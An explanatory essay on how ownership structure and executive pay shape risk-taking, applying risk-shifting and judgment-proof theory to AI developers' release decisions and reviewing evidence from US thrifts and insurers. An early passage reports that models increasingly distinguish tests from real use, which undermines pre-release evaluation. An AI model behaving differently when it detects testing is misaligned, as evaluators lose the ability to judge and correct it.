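# How ownership form and leader pay shape risk-taking at AI developers

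## Forms of ownership and who bears the losses

A company's ownership form is the legal arrangement that determines who receives its profits and who controls it. Ownership form and leaders' pay both affect how much risk a company takes, because the people who gain when a gamble succeeds are often not the people who lose when it fails. Economists have studied this problem closely since the 1970s. Much of their evidence comes from finance, where savings institutions and insurers with different kinds of owners do similar business in the same markets. Most of the rest comes from research on executive pay.

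The same question now arises for developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some are ordinary companies, while others have unusual legal forms that their founders adopted partly to keep commercial pressure from determining every decision. The most important decision here is when to release a model or scale up to a larger one. Moving sooner, with less testing, gives a developer a better chance of a large gain, since it may reach customers before its rivals do, but also a greater chance of an accident.

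Outsiders have had limited say in that decision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management by developers was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. They also found that testing before release had become harder to do reliably, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The people inside a company therefore largely decide how much testing is enough, so it helps to know what each of them stands to gain or lose.

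### Fixed claims, residual claims and limited liability

Almost everyone who deals with a company holds a claim on it. A fixed claim is a right to a set sum, such as a deposit, a loan or an insurance payout. A residual claim is a right to whatever remains after the company pays the fixed claims. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) explained that companies divide claims this way because when one group takes on most of the uncertainty, everyone else can agree to a set payment and spend less effort watching the business.

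Fixed claims on a developer can be very large. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for its share sale showed $417bn in future leases of computing power and infrastructure.

Shareholders normally have limited liability, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares, however much the company owes. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, pointed out that this moves the risk of failure to creditors rather than removing it, and that creditors charge higher interest for bearing it. They argued that limited liability survives because the alternative is so cumbersome. If every shareholder of General Motors were liable for its debts, each would need to keep track of the company's liabilities and all the other shareholders' wealth.

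### The main forms, and which developer has which

In a stock company, shareholders hold the residual claims and are separate from the company's customers and creditors. A mutual has no outside shareholders. Its depositors or policyholders hold both the fixed and the residual claims, so a person with a savings account there is also an owner in a limited sense. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) describes these limits at thrifts, the US savings institutions that lend mainly for housing. Depositors in a mutual thrift cannot sell their ownership interest, and they typically either don't vote or give management their votes by proxy. Mutuals have also traditionally had to build capital from retained earnings, which would make the form a poor fit for a business that spends money as fast as an AI developer does.

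A nonprofit may earn a surplus but has no owners to pay it to. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A profit cap limits what investors or staff may receive, and anything above the limit goes to another party. The mutual form and the profit cap change who gets the money, while public benefit status changes only the directors' duties.

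A company can also separate control rights, meaning powers to elect directors, block decisions or remove leaders, from claims on profit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted five classes of common stock in Anthropic's filing, only one of which was for sale.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, tracks developers' legal forms in its AI Safety Index. The legal forms below come from the index, updated with changes through December 2026.

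- OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which also owns part of it. Its for-profit arm had a profit cap before the restructuring of October 2025. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a possible share listing, with the timing undecided, as Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported.
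- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that went public in November 2026. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), no company of this form has had a higher value.
- SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a conventional stock company. xAI itself had benefit status from April 2023 but gave it up in May 2024.
- Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, is a conventional stock company.
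- Meta is a conventional stock company.

No large developer is a mutual. Anthropic's stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that the duty to weigh this purpose against shareholders' interests could lead some investors to discount the shares. Such a duty matters only when the purpose and shareholders' interests conflict. A simple example shows how that happens and who else has a stake.

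### The $60bn example

Suppose a developer owes its lenders $60bn and has a new model almost ready. Under a careful plan it tests for longer, and the company is then worth $120bn for certain. Under a fast plan it releases at once. If all goes well the company is worth $190bn, and if there is an accident it is worth $20bn. The odds are equal, so the fast plan leaves the company worth $105bn on average. The accident also costs outsiders $200bn. (These are invented figures, they ignore interest, and a one-in-two chance of disaster is there only to keep the arithmetic easy.)

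| $bn | Careful plan | Fast plan, success | Fast plan, accident | Fast plan, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Shareholders | 60 | 130 | 0 | 65 |
| Whole company | 120 | 190 | 20 | 105 |
| Outsiders | 0 | 0 | −200 | −100 |
| Society | 120 | 190 | −180 | 5 |

Shareholders get $60bn from the careful plan and $65bn on average from the fast one, so they prefer the fast plan. But lenders get $20bn less on average under the fast plan, which reduces the company's total value from $120bn to an average of $105bn. An owner who held all the shares and loans would bear the full $15bn loss, and so would test for longer.

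Which plan shareholders prefer depends on how much the company owes. If it owed only $40bn, they would get $80bn from the careful plan and an average of $75bn from the fast one, so they would choose the careful plan without outside pressure. Once the debt exceeds $50bn, they prefer the fast plan, because they avoid enough of the loss in the bad outcome to make the gamble worthwhile.

For society, the comparison is between $120bn and $5bn. Of the $115bn difference, $15bn is value the company loses and $100bn is external harm, meaning damage to people who are not owners, creditors or customers and may never be compensated. Shareholders leave external harm out of their calculation, and so would an owner who held every claim. That owner chooses the careful plan here because the fast plan is also a bad bet for the company.

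### Owners against those who bear the losses

Risk-shifting means taking gambles whose gains go to the owners and whose losses fall largely on others. Jensen and Meckling studied the case of an owner who borrows first and then picks a project. They observed that nobody would lend $100m to a business whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would then have a strong incentive to bet on long shots.

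Shares in an indebted company are formally a call option, a right to buy something at a set price. The shareholders can take the company back from its creditors by paying off the debt, and they will do so only if the company is worth more than the debt. Their payoff is therefore the company's value minus the debt, or zero if the debt is larger. Wider swings in the company's value make the shares worth more even when its average value stays the same, because shareholders receive the larger gains while their payoff cannot fall below zero.

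Owners may come out ahead even when the riskier project is worth less on average. Write V for the value of the whole company, B for the value of the creditors' claims and S for the value of the shares, with 1 for the careful plan and 2 for the fast one. Then

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂).

The owners' gain equals the creditors' loss minus the value that the worse project destroys. In the example, that is $20bn minus $15bn, or $5bn.

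Lenders who expect the owners to choose the fast plan will lend only $40bn in return for a promise of $60bn. The owners then have $40bn in cash and shares worth $65bn. This is $15bn less than the $60bn in cash and $60bn in shares they would have had if they could have made a believable promise of caution. Jensen and Meckling call such a loss an agency cost, a term that also covers what the parties spend on monitoring each other and on guarantees of good behaviour. Because owners bear this cost, they have a reason to accept loan terms that restrict what they may do. In *Stockholder, Manager, and Creditor Interests*, Jensen and Smith analysed such terms in bond, lease and insurance contracts.

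Economists disagreed from the start about how much this conflict matters. Eugene Fama and Merton Miller wrote in 1972 that conflicts between bondholders and shareholders were probably unimportant, because a good investment generally benefits both. Jensen and Meckling replied that the conflict's importance was an empirical question and that some projects help shareholders while lowering the firm's total value. Both positions fit the example, where the conflict arises with $60bn of debt but not with $40bn.

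Lenders have little reason to protect themselves when somebody else guarantees the debt. Governments insure bank deposits, for example, so depositors have little reason to monitor how the bank uses their money. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated the guarantee as an option too. In effect, the bank can sell its assets to the insurer for the amount of the deposits, and the insurer must cover any shortfall. As the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains, the standard option-pricing formula gives the cost of the insurance from the value and volatility of the assets, among other inputs. Sharpe (1977), in *Bank Capital Adequacy, Deposit Insurance and Security Values, Part I*, similarly found that riskier assets of the same total value make the bank's shares worth more and raise the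 insurer's potential bill.

If a government guaranteed the developer's $60bn debt, the guarantee would cost the government nothing under the careful plan. Under the fast plan, the government would pay $40bn half the time, or $20bn on average. Lenders would no longer care which plan the company chose, so they would stop charging more for the fast one. Balla and colleagues note that the incentive to take risks is strongest when a bank is low on capital, and that owners with a valuable business to lose have more reason to be careful. Developers have no deposit insurance, so the parallel with banks applies only if their lenders expect a government rescue.

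Accident victims are in a weaker position than any lender because they have no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for the risk beforehand. They must rely on a court ordering the company to pay afterwards. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm will treat the penalty as $30,000, because there is nothing more to take. He also considered an electricity company with assets of $100m that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

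In the model behind this, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, ℓ is the size of the harm, and y is the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for any harm he causes instead minimises x + p(x)y. If y is well below ℓ, he takes too little care, and if y is low enough, he takes none.

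If the developer is liable for the $200bn, shareholders still face the same choice of $65bn against $60bn. After an accident the company has $20bn left, which lenders and victims must divide, but shareholders would have received nothing even without the liability.

Removing the debt does not always help either. Suppose a developer has no debt and a single owner, and success is worth $250bn instead of $190bn. Liability takes everything the company has after an accident, so the fast plan brings the owner either $250bn or nothing. That averages $125bn, against $120bn for the careful plan. The owner therefore chooses the fast plan, which yields society $35bn on average. This limits the lessons to be drawn from mutuals, which put owners and creditors in the same position. That may restrain gambles at creditors' expense, but it does nothing comparable for people outside the company.

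Even a developer with a high valuation might be unable to compensate the victims of a severe accident. Anthropic filed for its listing at a valuation of $965bn, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). Much of such a valuation must consist of profits that investors expect in later years, and the accident could wipe out those expectations just as victims were making their claims.

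Shavell considered the possible remedies and found a weakness in each. Compulsory insurance makes the injurer pay for expected harm through the premium, but the injurer may take less care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the injurer is. An electricity company worth $200m with a compulsory $1bn policy might cut its safety inspections, because the insurer would cover the loss. This seems a serious difficulty for AI, where even developers have trouble telling whether their own tests are sound. Minimum asset requirements shut out some firms that could have paid for the expected harm. Direct safety regulation is only as good as the rules the regulator can write. The problem these remedies address is milder under a negligence rule, because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing.

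The model has limits. Shavell (2005) pointed out that the injurers in a later version are individuals, and that many but not all of the conclusions carry over to firms. Dari Mattiacci (2003) added that the effect on care depends largely on the kind of precaution available. The tendency to engage in too much risky activity, as distinct from carelessness in carrying it out, is most relevant to whether to release or scale an AI model at all.

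### Managers against owners

In a large company, shareholders seldom make the decision themselves, although we have assumed so far that they do. Jensen and Meckling thought it seriously misleading to treat a firm as a person with its own motives, because its conduct results from many people's conflicting aims. The second conflict is between the managers who run the company and the owners whose money is at stake.

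Fama and Jensen traced the problem to managers who start and carry out decisions without bearing a major share of the effects on wealth. They argued that organisations whose managers are not the main residual claimants survive by having some people propose and carry out decisions, and others approve them, check the results and set rewards. They applied this argument to large stock companies, mutuals, professional partnerships and nonprofits. At an AI developer, executives would propose a release date and a board could refuse it. In their account, though, the board's task is to protect residual claimants, so a board that did this perfectly would push the developer in the example towards the fast plan.

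Balla and colleagues list other things that managers left to themselves may want: comfortable perks, a larger empire, and less risk, so as to keep their jobs. Empire-building could well make a manager reckless, but the wish to keep a job usually makes managers more cautious, and the example gives an idea of how much.

Suppose the chief executive owns a thousandth of the shares, a stake that would be worth $60m under the careful plan and $65m on average under the fast plan. Suppose also that an accident would cost the chief executive the job and $20m in future pay. On average, the fast plan then adds $5m to the value of the chief executive's shares but costs $10m in lost pay. The chief executive would therefore rather test the model, even though the shareholders want to release it.

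Concentrated wealth also makes managers cautious. A pension fund with shares in a thousand companies loses little when one of them fails, so it can judge each gamble by its average result. A chief executive usually has their only job and much of their wealth in one company. Fama and Jensen argued that in small firms, decision-makers who are also owners rationally value uncertain income less than diversified investors would, and so invest less in risky projects. This caution is a drawback for ordinary shareholders, but it may be the manager's most useful trait for lenders and bystanders.

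Stock companies can align managers' interests with shareholders' by paying them in shares and options, and managers who neglect the share price may face a takeover. Balla and colleagues observe that neither pressure operates in a mutual, whose managers are hard to remove unless the institution is close to failure. That leaves room for waste and excessive pay, but it also weakens the incentive to gamble at the deposit insurer's expense, which may partly explain why mutual thrifts failed less often than stock thrifts after the US housing boom.

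Paying leaders in shares, however, can make them more or less cautious. If the chief executive's stake rises from a thousandth to a hundredth, the average gain from the fast plan grows to $50m, far more than the $10m of pay at risk. A chief executive who cared only about averages would side with the shareholders. But the choice is now also between $600m for certain and an even chance of $1.3bn or nothing. Someone whose satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, a common textbook way to represent dislike of risk, would value that gamble at only $325m and still choose to test. Options can shift the choice back towards the fast plan, because they gain from large rises in the share price and cannot fall below zero. Researchers who study pay therefore measure separately how a leader's wealth responds to the company's value and to the volatility of its share price.

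## Savings institutions: mutual and stock owners compared

Some of the best evidence on how ownership affects risk comes from US thrifts, because mutual and stock thrifts have done the same kind of business for decades. Balla and colleagues point out that both forms follow the same regulations and differ only in governance and in mutuals' limited ability to raise outside capital. Both also take insured deposits, so the deposit insurer bears most of the cost when either fails.

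Many thrifts also converted from mutual to stock ownership, which lets researchers study the same institution under both forms. *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management* (Schrand and Unal, 1998) reports 571 such conversions between 1983 and 1988, compared with 130 between 1975 and 1982. Stock thrifts managed 30% of the industry's assets at the end of 1982 and 74% at the end of 1988.

The conversions came during a crisis. Interest rates rose sharply in the early 1980s, and thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old fixed-rate mortgages. Congress loosened the rules so that thrifts could expand into other business. Their assets then grew by 56% between 1982 and 1985 as they moved from home mortgages into riskier loans, according to *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance* (Sharma and Banerjee, 2019). When many of those loans went bad, the deposit insurer lacked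 the money to close every insolvent thrift. The ones it dealt with in 1988 had been insolvent for an average of 42 months, during which their shareholders had almost nothing to lose by taking big risks.

Most research on thrift ownership deals with that period, but the most detailed comparison of failures covers the housing boom and bust of the 2000s, when regulation was tighter and thrifts started out in better financial health.

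### Failures after the housing boom

Balla and colleagues began with 1,160 thrifts that were operating at the end of 2006, had less than $10bn in assets and had been open for at least five years. They excluded thrifts owned by other kinds of business, such as insurers and stockbrokers. By the end of 2013, 17 of the 743 mutuals (2.3%) and 48 of the 417 stock thrifts (11.5%) had failed.

Stock thrifts might have failed more often because they were already weaker, or because they operated in states where house prices fell furthest. To account for this, Balla and colleagues estimated a probit model, which relates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to several characteristics. The model included each thrift's size, capital, earnings, overdue loans, reserves against losses, uninsured deposits and mix of property loans at the end of 2006. It also included the largest rise in unemployment and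 the largest fall in house prices in the thrift's home state over the next seven years.

Mutuals still failed less often, and the difference was statistically significant. The model gives a failure rate of 2.47% when every characteristic is at its average. Treating all the thrifts as stock companies adds about two percentage points to that rate, nearly as much as lowering capital by one standard deviation. The model's coefficients imply that an otherwise average thrift had roughly a 1.7% chance of failing as a mutual and a 4.5% chance as a stock company. The stock thrift was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to fail, compared with five times in the raw figures.

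The lower ratio may understate the effect of ownership, because the model holds lending constant and owners influence lending. Loans for construction and land development were the only kind that predicted failure. Home mortgages did not, even though the crisis centred on housing. Balla and colleagues infer that small thrifts mostly avoided the worst mortgages and were hurt by their loans to property developers. Construction and land loans made up 9.8% of the average stock thrift's assets but only 4.2% of the average mutual's. Of the 81 thrifts with more than a fifth of their assets in these loans, 67 were stock companies. Twenty of the 81 failed, accounting for almost a third of all failures in the sample.

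The main exception in the results is the group of 735 thrifts overseen by the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that Congress later abolished. In that group, 12.7% of stock thrifts and 2.9% of mutuals failed, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the model allowed for other characteristics. Construction lending probably explains much of the change, since 55 of the agency's stock thrifts had more than a fifth of their assets in it, compared with three of its mutuals. If stock ownership led thrifts to lend heavily to property developers, and those loans then caused them to fail, the model would show the failures as an effect of the loans. Whether the result counts against an effect of ownership therefore depends on why the stock thrifts made those loans.

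### Risks taken during the boom

At the end of 2001, just after a recession, both kinds of thrift held few construction loans. Balla and colleagues therefore treated the next five years as a period in which each thrift chose how much risk to add. They studied the 1,123 thrifts that survived until the end of 2006 and controlled for initial size and capital, house-price growth in the home state, and the supervising agency.

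Mutuals added less risk on all four measures:

- The share of their assets in construction and land loans rose by 1.8 percentage points less than at stock thrifts. The average rise for the whole sample was 2.6 points.
- Their total assets grew by 19 percentage points less over the five years.
- They were less likely to take deposits through brokers, a source of funds long associated with risky banks.
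- Their Z-scores were about 60% higher. A Z-score measures how many standard deviations earnings would have to fall to wipe out a thrift's capital, so a higher score means a safer thrift.

This comparison includes only survivors, so the results could mislead if the missing stock thrifts were unusually safe or unusually risky. Of the stock thrifts open in 2001, 35% had disappeared by the end of 2006, nearly all through mergers, compared with 4% of mutuals. Balla and colleagues ran a statistical correction on three of the measures and found no sign of this problem for construction lending or growth. But the correction cut the difference in Z-scores by more than three-quarters, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

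Stock thrifts seem to have been less careful with ordinary mortgages too. Mutuals' peak rate of overdue home loans during the bust was about 15% lower than stock thrifts', after allowing for size, construction lending and the local economy. The gap was clear only among thrifts under the Office of Thrift Supervision, the reverse of the pattern for failures. There is no obvious reason why the regulator would matter in opposite ways for the two results, and the difference between regulators may be noise.

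The evidence that stock thrifts chose more risk is therefore fairly strong, but ownership explains only a small part of what individual thrifts did. There were many cautious stock thrifts and a few incautious mutuals. Ownership, size, capital, house prices and supervisor together explained only 5% of the variation in how much construction lending grew.

### Thrifts that changed form

Stock thrifts and mutuals may differ in ways that a comparison between them doesn't measure, such as the temperament of the people running them. Studying the same thrift before and after it converts to stock ownership removes some of these differences. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, used both methods. He found that stock thrifts had more variable profits than mutuals between 1982 and 1988, and that thrifts that converted put more money into risky assets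 and had more variable profits afterward.

Esty's companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), compares one stock thrift with one mutual from 1983 to 1988. The two had been similar before 1983. One then converted to stock ownership and only afterward adopted a riskier financial strategy. That strategy eventually caused it to fail, but by then it had made significant payouts to its controlling shareholders.

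Those payouts make risk-shifting worse, because every dividend reduces what shareholders stand to lose. Two thrifts are too few to show how common this behaviour was, but Balla and colleagues cite broader evidence from Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan, who studied conversions between 1979 and 1992. They found that insolvent and nearly insolvent thrifts were paying dividends when they could have kept the money to absorb losses.

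Converted thrifts did not take more of every kind of risk. Schrand and Unal compared 81 large thrifts that converted between 1984 and 1988 with established stock thrifts and with mutuals that stayed mutual. They separated two risks in every loan: interest-rate risk, the chance that rates will move against the lender, and credit risk, the chance that the borrower will not repay. A thrift can expect to earn something for taking credit risk because it may know more than other investors about local borrowers, but it has no such advantage in predicting interest rates.

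After conversion, thrifts took on more credit risk and hedged more of their interest-rate risk. They used more derivatives, contracts whose value depends on interest rates, as soon as they converted. About five quarters later, their exposure to interest rates had fallen to roughly the level of established stock thrifts. Credit risk rose more slowly. Schrand and Unal measured it by the share of assets in property held as an investment, which started to rise relative to stock thrifts three quarters after conversion. By the ninth quarter, the converted thrifts had closed only about 15% of the gap. Schrand and Unal nevertheless concluded in the published version that total risk rose.

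A company that spends more on one kind of safety does not necessarily become safer overall, so judging it by its visible precautions can be misleading. A converted thrift, for example, could point to a better-hedged balance sheet while taking more of the risk that might make money for its owners.

Conversion changed a thrift's ownership and also brought in cash, typically at least as much as the capital the thrift already had. Schrand and Unal found that converting thrifts' assets grew by 2.5% a quarter before conversion and 3.2% afterwards, while those of mutuals that stayed mutual grew by 1.7%. Some of the extra growth must have come from having more money to lend. The thrifts that raised the most capital relative to their independent valuations also increased credit risk and cut interest-rate risk the most.

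Timing is a further difficulty. Simons (1992) reported that most conversions in New England happened after 1983, so many coincided with a regional boom. *Understanding the Experience of Converted New England Savings Banks*, by Eccles and O'Keefe, described how financial institutions there grew quickly in the boom, particularly through commercial property loans, and ran into trouble when the economy turned. A newly converted thrift with cash to lend in a booming property market might have made bad loans whoever owned it. Thrifts also chose whether to convert, and the more ambitious ones may have been keener to do so.

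In a later study, *Financial Condition and Performance of Savings and Loans*, Jahera, Page and Hudson (2006) concluded that conversion by itself did not significantly alter thrifts' financial strategy or performance. They examined 154 thrifts that converted in 1992 and 1993, after the worst of the crisis had passed. They tracked capital, profits and several kinds of investment for up to three years before and after conversion, and compared the changes with those at other stock and mutual thrifts.

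The study's figures leave some room for doubt. Converted thrifts' holdings of bonds rated below investment grade rose by 0.59 percentage points in the three years after conversion. In the three years from 1992, the same holdings rose by 0.62 points at thrifts that were stock companies throughout and by 0.05 points at mutuals. On this measure, the converted thrifts behaved like stock thrifts. But their direct investments, another risky category, fell. Only 63 of the 154 thrifts had data for the third year, and the study did not separately measure construction loans, which would later predict failure.

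Even if the result is correct, it fits the theory reasonably well. Jahera and colleagues cite earlier work on conversions in the same two years, which found that tangible capital averaged 7.5% of assets before conversion and 10.8% afterwards. The legal minimum was 1.5%, rising to 3% over the following years. Shareholders with that much of their own money at stake gain less from gambling at the insurer's expense. The thrifts that converted in the 1980s did so when capital was scarcer, supervision was looser and a failed thrift still had a chance of being rescued.

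### When the government stopped rescuing failed thrifts

Until 1989, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation insured thrifts' deposits. When a thrift failed, the insurer could sell it, close it and pay off the depositors, or give it money to stay open. Only the last option left existing shareholders with anything. Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* reports that the insurer gave nearly 70% of failed thrifts money to stay open, whether bad luck or bad management had caused the trouble. Shareholders could therefore reasonably expect to keep something even if their gambles went wrong.

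In February 1989 President George H. W. Bush announced that the insurer, by then insolvent itself, would close. The agency that took over failed thrifts could sell or liquidate them but could not keep them going. Rescues fell from 158 in 1988 to three in 1989 and none in later years.

The 1989 change gives a cleaner test of risk-shifting than most comparisons of stock and mutual thrifts. It left ownership as it was but made failure much more expensive for shareholders, who now stood to lose everything. It made little difference to a mutual's depositors, because deposit insurance covered them up to the same limit before and after. If shareholders had been gambling because somebody else would cover the losses, they should have taken less risk after the change. If stock thrifts had taken more risk only because bolder people ran them, those people would have had no special reason to become cautious.

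On the whole, they did pull back. Sharma and Banerjee compared the balance sheets of 1,015 thrifts, 207 of them stock companies, in the two years before the announcement and the two years after. They excluded thrifts that changed form, merged or failed before 1989. For each type of asset, they calculated how much its growth changed at stock thrifts, then subtracted the change at mutuals. Relative to mutuals, stock thrifts moved money into securities, which are safe and easy to sell, and away from loans on apartment buildings, which are riskier. Stock thrifts also relied less on deposits from brokers.

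Sharma and Banerjee estimated that if the stock thrifts had responded as mutuals did, they would have made another $2.14bn in high-risk loans and held $4.5bn less in securities. That is about $10m more in high-risk loans and $22m less in securities for each stock thrift.

In contrast to the other results, construction loans and direct investments in property rose at stock thrifts relative to mutuals. Sharma notes that property lending was growing across the industry, but this does not fully explain the result, because a trend that affected both kinds of thrift equally would not change the difference between them. Sharma and Banerjee also suggest that stock thrifts swapped one kind of risky asset for another. That seems more plausible, and it would mean that the withdrawal of rescues reduced risk-taking without ending it.

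Another weakness of the test is that some of the $2.14bn may be the result of regulation. In August 1989 Congress passed a law that raised capital requirements, capped commercial property loans, banned thrifts from holding junk bonds and restricted the use of brokers by thrifts short of capital. These rules applied to both kinds of thrift, and Sharma argues that comparing the two removes their effect. But the same rule can affect a thrift more if it has less capital and riskier assets, and such thrifts were more often stock thrifts. The drop in brokered deposits, for example, could be due as much to the new restrictions as to the loss of rescues.

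A separate analysis offers some evidence that rescues mattered. Sharma and Banerjee grouped thrifts by financial characteristics instead of ownership and found the largest response among those they judged most likely to fail. These thrifts increased the share of their assets in securities by 5.2 percentage points relative to safer ones. The prospect of a rescue is worth most to a thrift that may soon need one, though weak thrifts would also have been most affected by the new capital rules.

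Researchers explain mutuals' caution in two different ways. Sharma argues that depositors who also own the thrift gain nothing when it increases profits at the expense of what it can pay on deposits, because the profits and the deposit payments both belong to them. Schrand and Unal consider the depositors' wishes irrelevant, since depositors own a mutual without controlling it. Its managers were effectively the owners, and they typically earned a fixed salary, so they could lose their jobs if a gamble failed but gained nothing if it succeeded.

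The disagreement matters to anyone designing a company. If Sharma is right, giving customers or creditors ownership helps make a company cautious. If Schrand and Unal are right, that would achieve little by itself, and caution would depend on paying managers a fixed salary and shielding them from pressure to raise profits. The second explanation seems stronger for thrifts, because few depositors vote and insured depositors have little to fear from a failure.

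### Selling a minority stake

Since 1987 a mutual thrift has been able to raise money from investors without converting completely to stock ownership. It does this through a mutual holding company, a parent company that belongs to the thrift's depositors. Usually, the parent owns most of a second company, which owns the thrift. Investors can buy and trade the second company's remaining shares, but they always hold a minority. The depositors elect the parent's directors, who control both the second company and the thrift.

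Outside investors subject a thrift to some of the pressures of a stock company. They want dividends, and the parent typically gives up its own share of each dividend so that more can go to them. This makes the shares easier to sell, but it takes money out of the thrift that could have stayed there for its depositors. The thrift can also pay its managers in shares.

In their 2006 sample, Balla and colleagues found 67 mutual thrifts that had sold shares in this way, and only one of them failed during the bust. The table compares these hybrids with the other thrifts. The figures for all mutuals include the hybrids, and the last three rows show figures for the median thrift in each group at the end of 2006.

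| | All mutuals | Hybrids | Stock thrifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of thrifts | 743 | 67 | 417 |
| Failed in 2007–13 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Capital, share of assets | 11.4% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Construction and land loans, share of assets | 2.6% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Asset growth over three years | 8% | 21% | 25% |

The hybrids grew almost as fast as stock thrifts but lent to property developers at only about half the rate. There were so few hybrids that one more or one fewer failure would noticeably change their failure rate, and Balla and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between hybrids and other mutuals. The difference between hybrids and stock thrifts is harder to attribute to chance, because about eight hybrids would have failed at the stock thrifts' rate.

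So a thrift could take outside investors' money and grow quickly without a stock thrift's risk of failure, at least while those investors remained a minority without control. OpenAI's structure is somewhat similar, since a nonprofit controls a company that also has outside investors. But some mutuals set up a holding company as a first step towards full conversion, and a thrift that expects to become a stock company may start behaving like one early. The hybrids' record covers only one downturn, which is too little to judge how long their restraint would last.

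### What mutuals give up

The clearest drawback of the mutual form is that mutuals must build capital mainly from profits. They therefore tend to hold more capital in advance, which makes them safer but limits how much they can lend. Among the thrifts that Jahera and colleagues studied, tangible capital rose by more than three percentage points of assets in the year they converted to stock ownership. The average mutual earned only about 0.4% of its assets in 2006, so it would need years of profits to add that much.

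Another drawback of mutual ownership is weak discipline of managers, because a poor manager at a mutual faces much less threat of a takeover. Between 2001 and 2006, only 31 of 806 mutuals merged into another institution, compared with 182 of 538 stock thrifts. Balla and colleagues found that thrifts with low earnings were more likely to disappear during those years, as one would expect if buyers look for badly run institutions to improve.

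Economists have often suspected that mutual managers use this freedom to spend too much on staff, offices and perks. The evidence is mixed. Jahera and colleagues list several studies from the 1980s and 1990s that found such overspending at mutuals, and others that found few differences between the two forms. The economist Loretta Mester found that mutual thrifts in California were inefficient in 1982 because they offered the wrong mix of products. But using data from 1991, after a decade of deregulation and stronger competition, she found that stock thrifts were on average less efficient than mutuals.

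Stock thrifts tended to earn more. In 2006 their average profit was about 0.7% of assets, compared with 0.4% for mutuals. This doesn't prove they were better managed, because a lender that takes more risk should earn more in good years, and 2006 was the end of a long boom, before the losses on construction loans. In a study of California thrifts in the 1970s, James Verbrugge and Steven Goldstein also found higher returns at stock thrifts, and thought the difference was consistent with the extra risk.

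## Insurers and European savings banks: does ownership cause the difference?

Mutual thrifts took less risk than stock thrifts, but mutual ownership may not be the cause, because firms may choose the ownership form that suits the risks they already face. This selection problem is easiest to see in property and casualty insurance, where mutuals and stock companies compete but tend to specialise. In *What It Means to be Mutual*, a report for the mutual insurers' trade association, Powell (2017) found that mutuals and the companies they own collected 79% of US farm insurance premiums in 2015 but only 10% of aircraft premiums. An aircraft insurer faces occasional enormous claims whether it is a mutual or a stock company.

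### Why stock companies might end up with riskier business

The best-known theory of this specialisation comes from the economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith. Laux and Muermann (2007), in *Mutual versus Stock Insurers*, summarise it as a trade-off in which stock companies are better at controlling managers, while mutuals avoid the conflict between owners and customers. Mutuals should therefore do best where managers have few decisions to make, as in ordinary home insurance, where past claims are a good guide to prices. Stock companies should do best where managers need freedom to use their judgement.

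Mayers and Smith (2013), in *On the Choice of Organizational Form*, give marine insurance in 1805 as an example of business in which managers need freedom to set prices. Early that year, an underwriter at Lloyd's of London charged an average of 8.5% to insure voyages home from the West Indies. The rate passed 15% after a French fleet arrived there, reached 16% as the fleet made for the English Channel, and fell to 11% after an indecisive battle. A manager who can double prices within months can also do a lot of damage, so owners need strong control over him. Business like this is risky whoever owns the insurer. If it mostly goes to stock companies, they will appear to take more risk even if ownership has no effect on anyone's behaviour.

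Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, argued in 1985 that mutuals protect customers from opportunistic owners. Policyholders pay first and rely on the insurer to pay them later. In the meantime, shareholders can gain at policyholders' expense by taking large dividends or having the insurer buy riskier investments. Powell notes that this danger grows with the length of the contract. Hansmann's argument also involves selection, since customers choose mutuals where they would otherwise be most exposed. But the argument works only if ownership affects behaviour.

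Some mutuals were safer partly because they chose safer members. *Organizational Form and Insurance Company Performance* (Born, Gentry and colleagues, 1998) reports that groups such as textile mills began setting up mutuals in the 1840s because they thought stock insurers overcharged them. The mutuals tried to admit only lower-risk members, inspected their property and advised them on preventing losses. Farmers in small mutuals also had a reason not to file minor claims, because doing so would raise their own premiums and their neighbours'.

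Laux and Muermann add a reason to do with capital. Suppose a hundred customers each pay $1,000, and their combined claims are equally likely to be $60,000 or $140,000. A mutual pays its customers $100,000 either way, covering all the claims plus a $40,000 dividend in the good year and only part of the claims in the bad one. A stock insurer with no capital would also run out of money in the bad year, but in the good year it would give the spare $40,000 to its shareholders, so its customers would get back only $80,000 on average.

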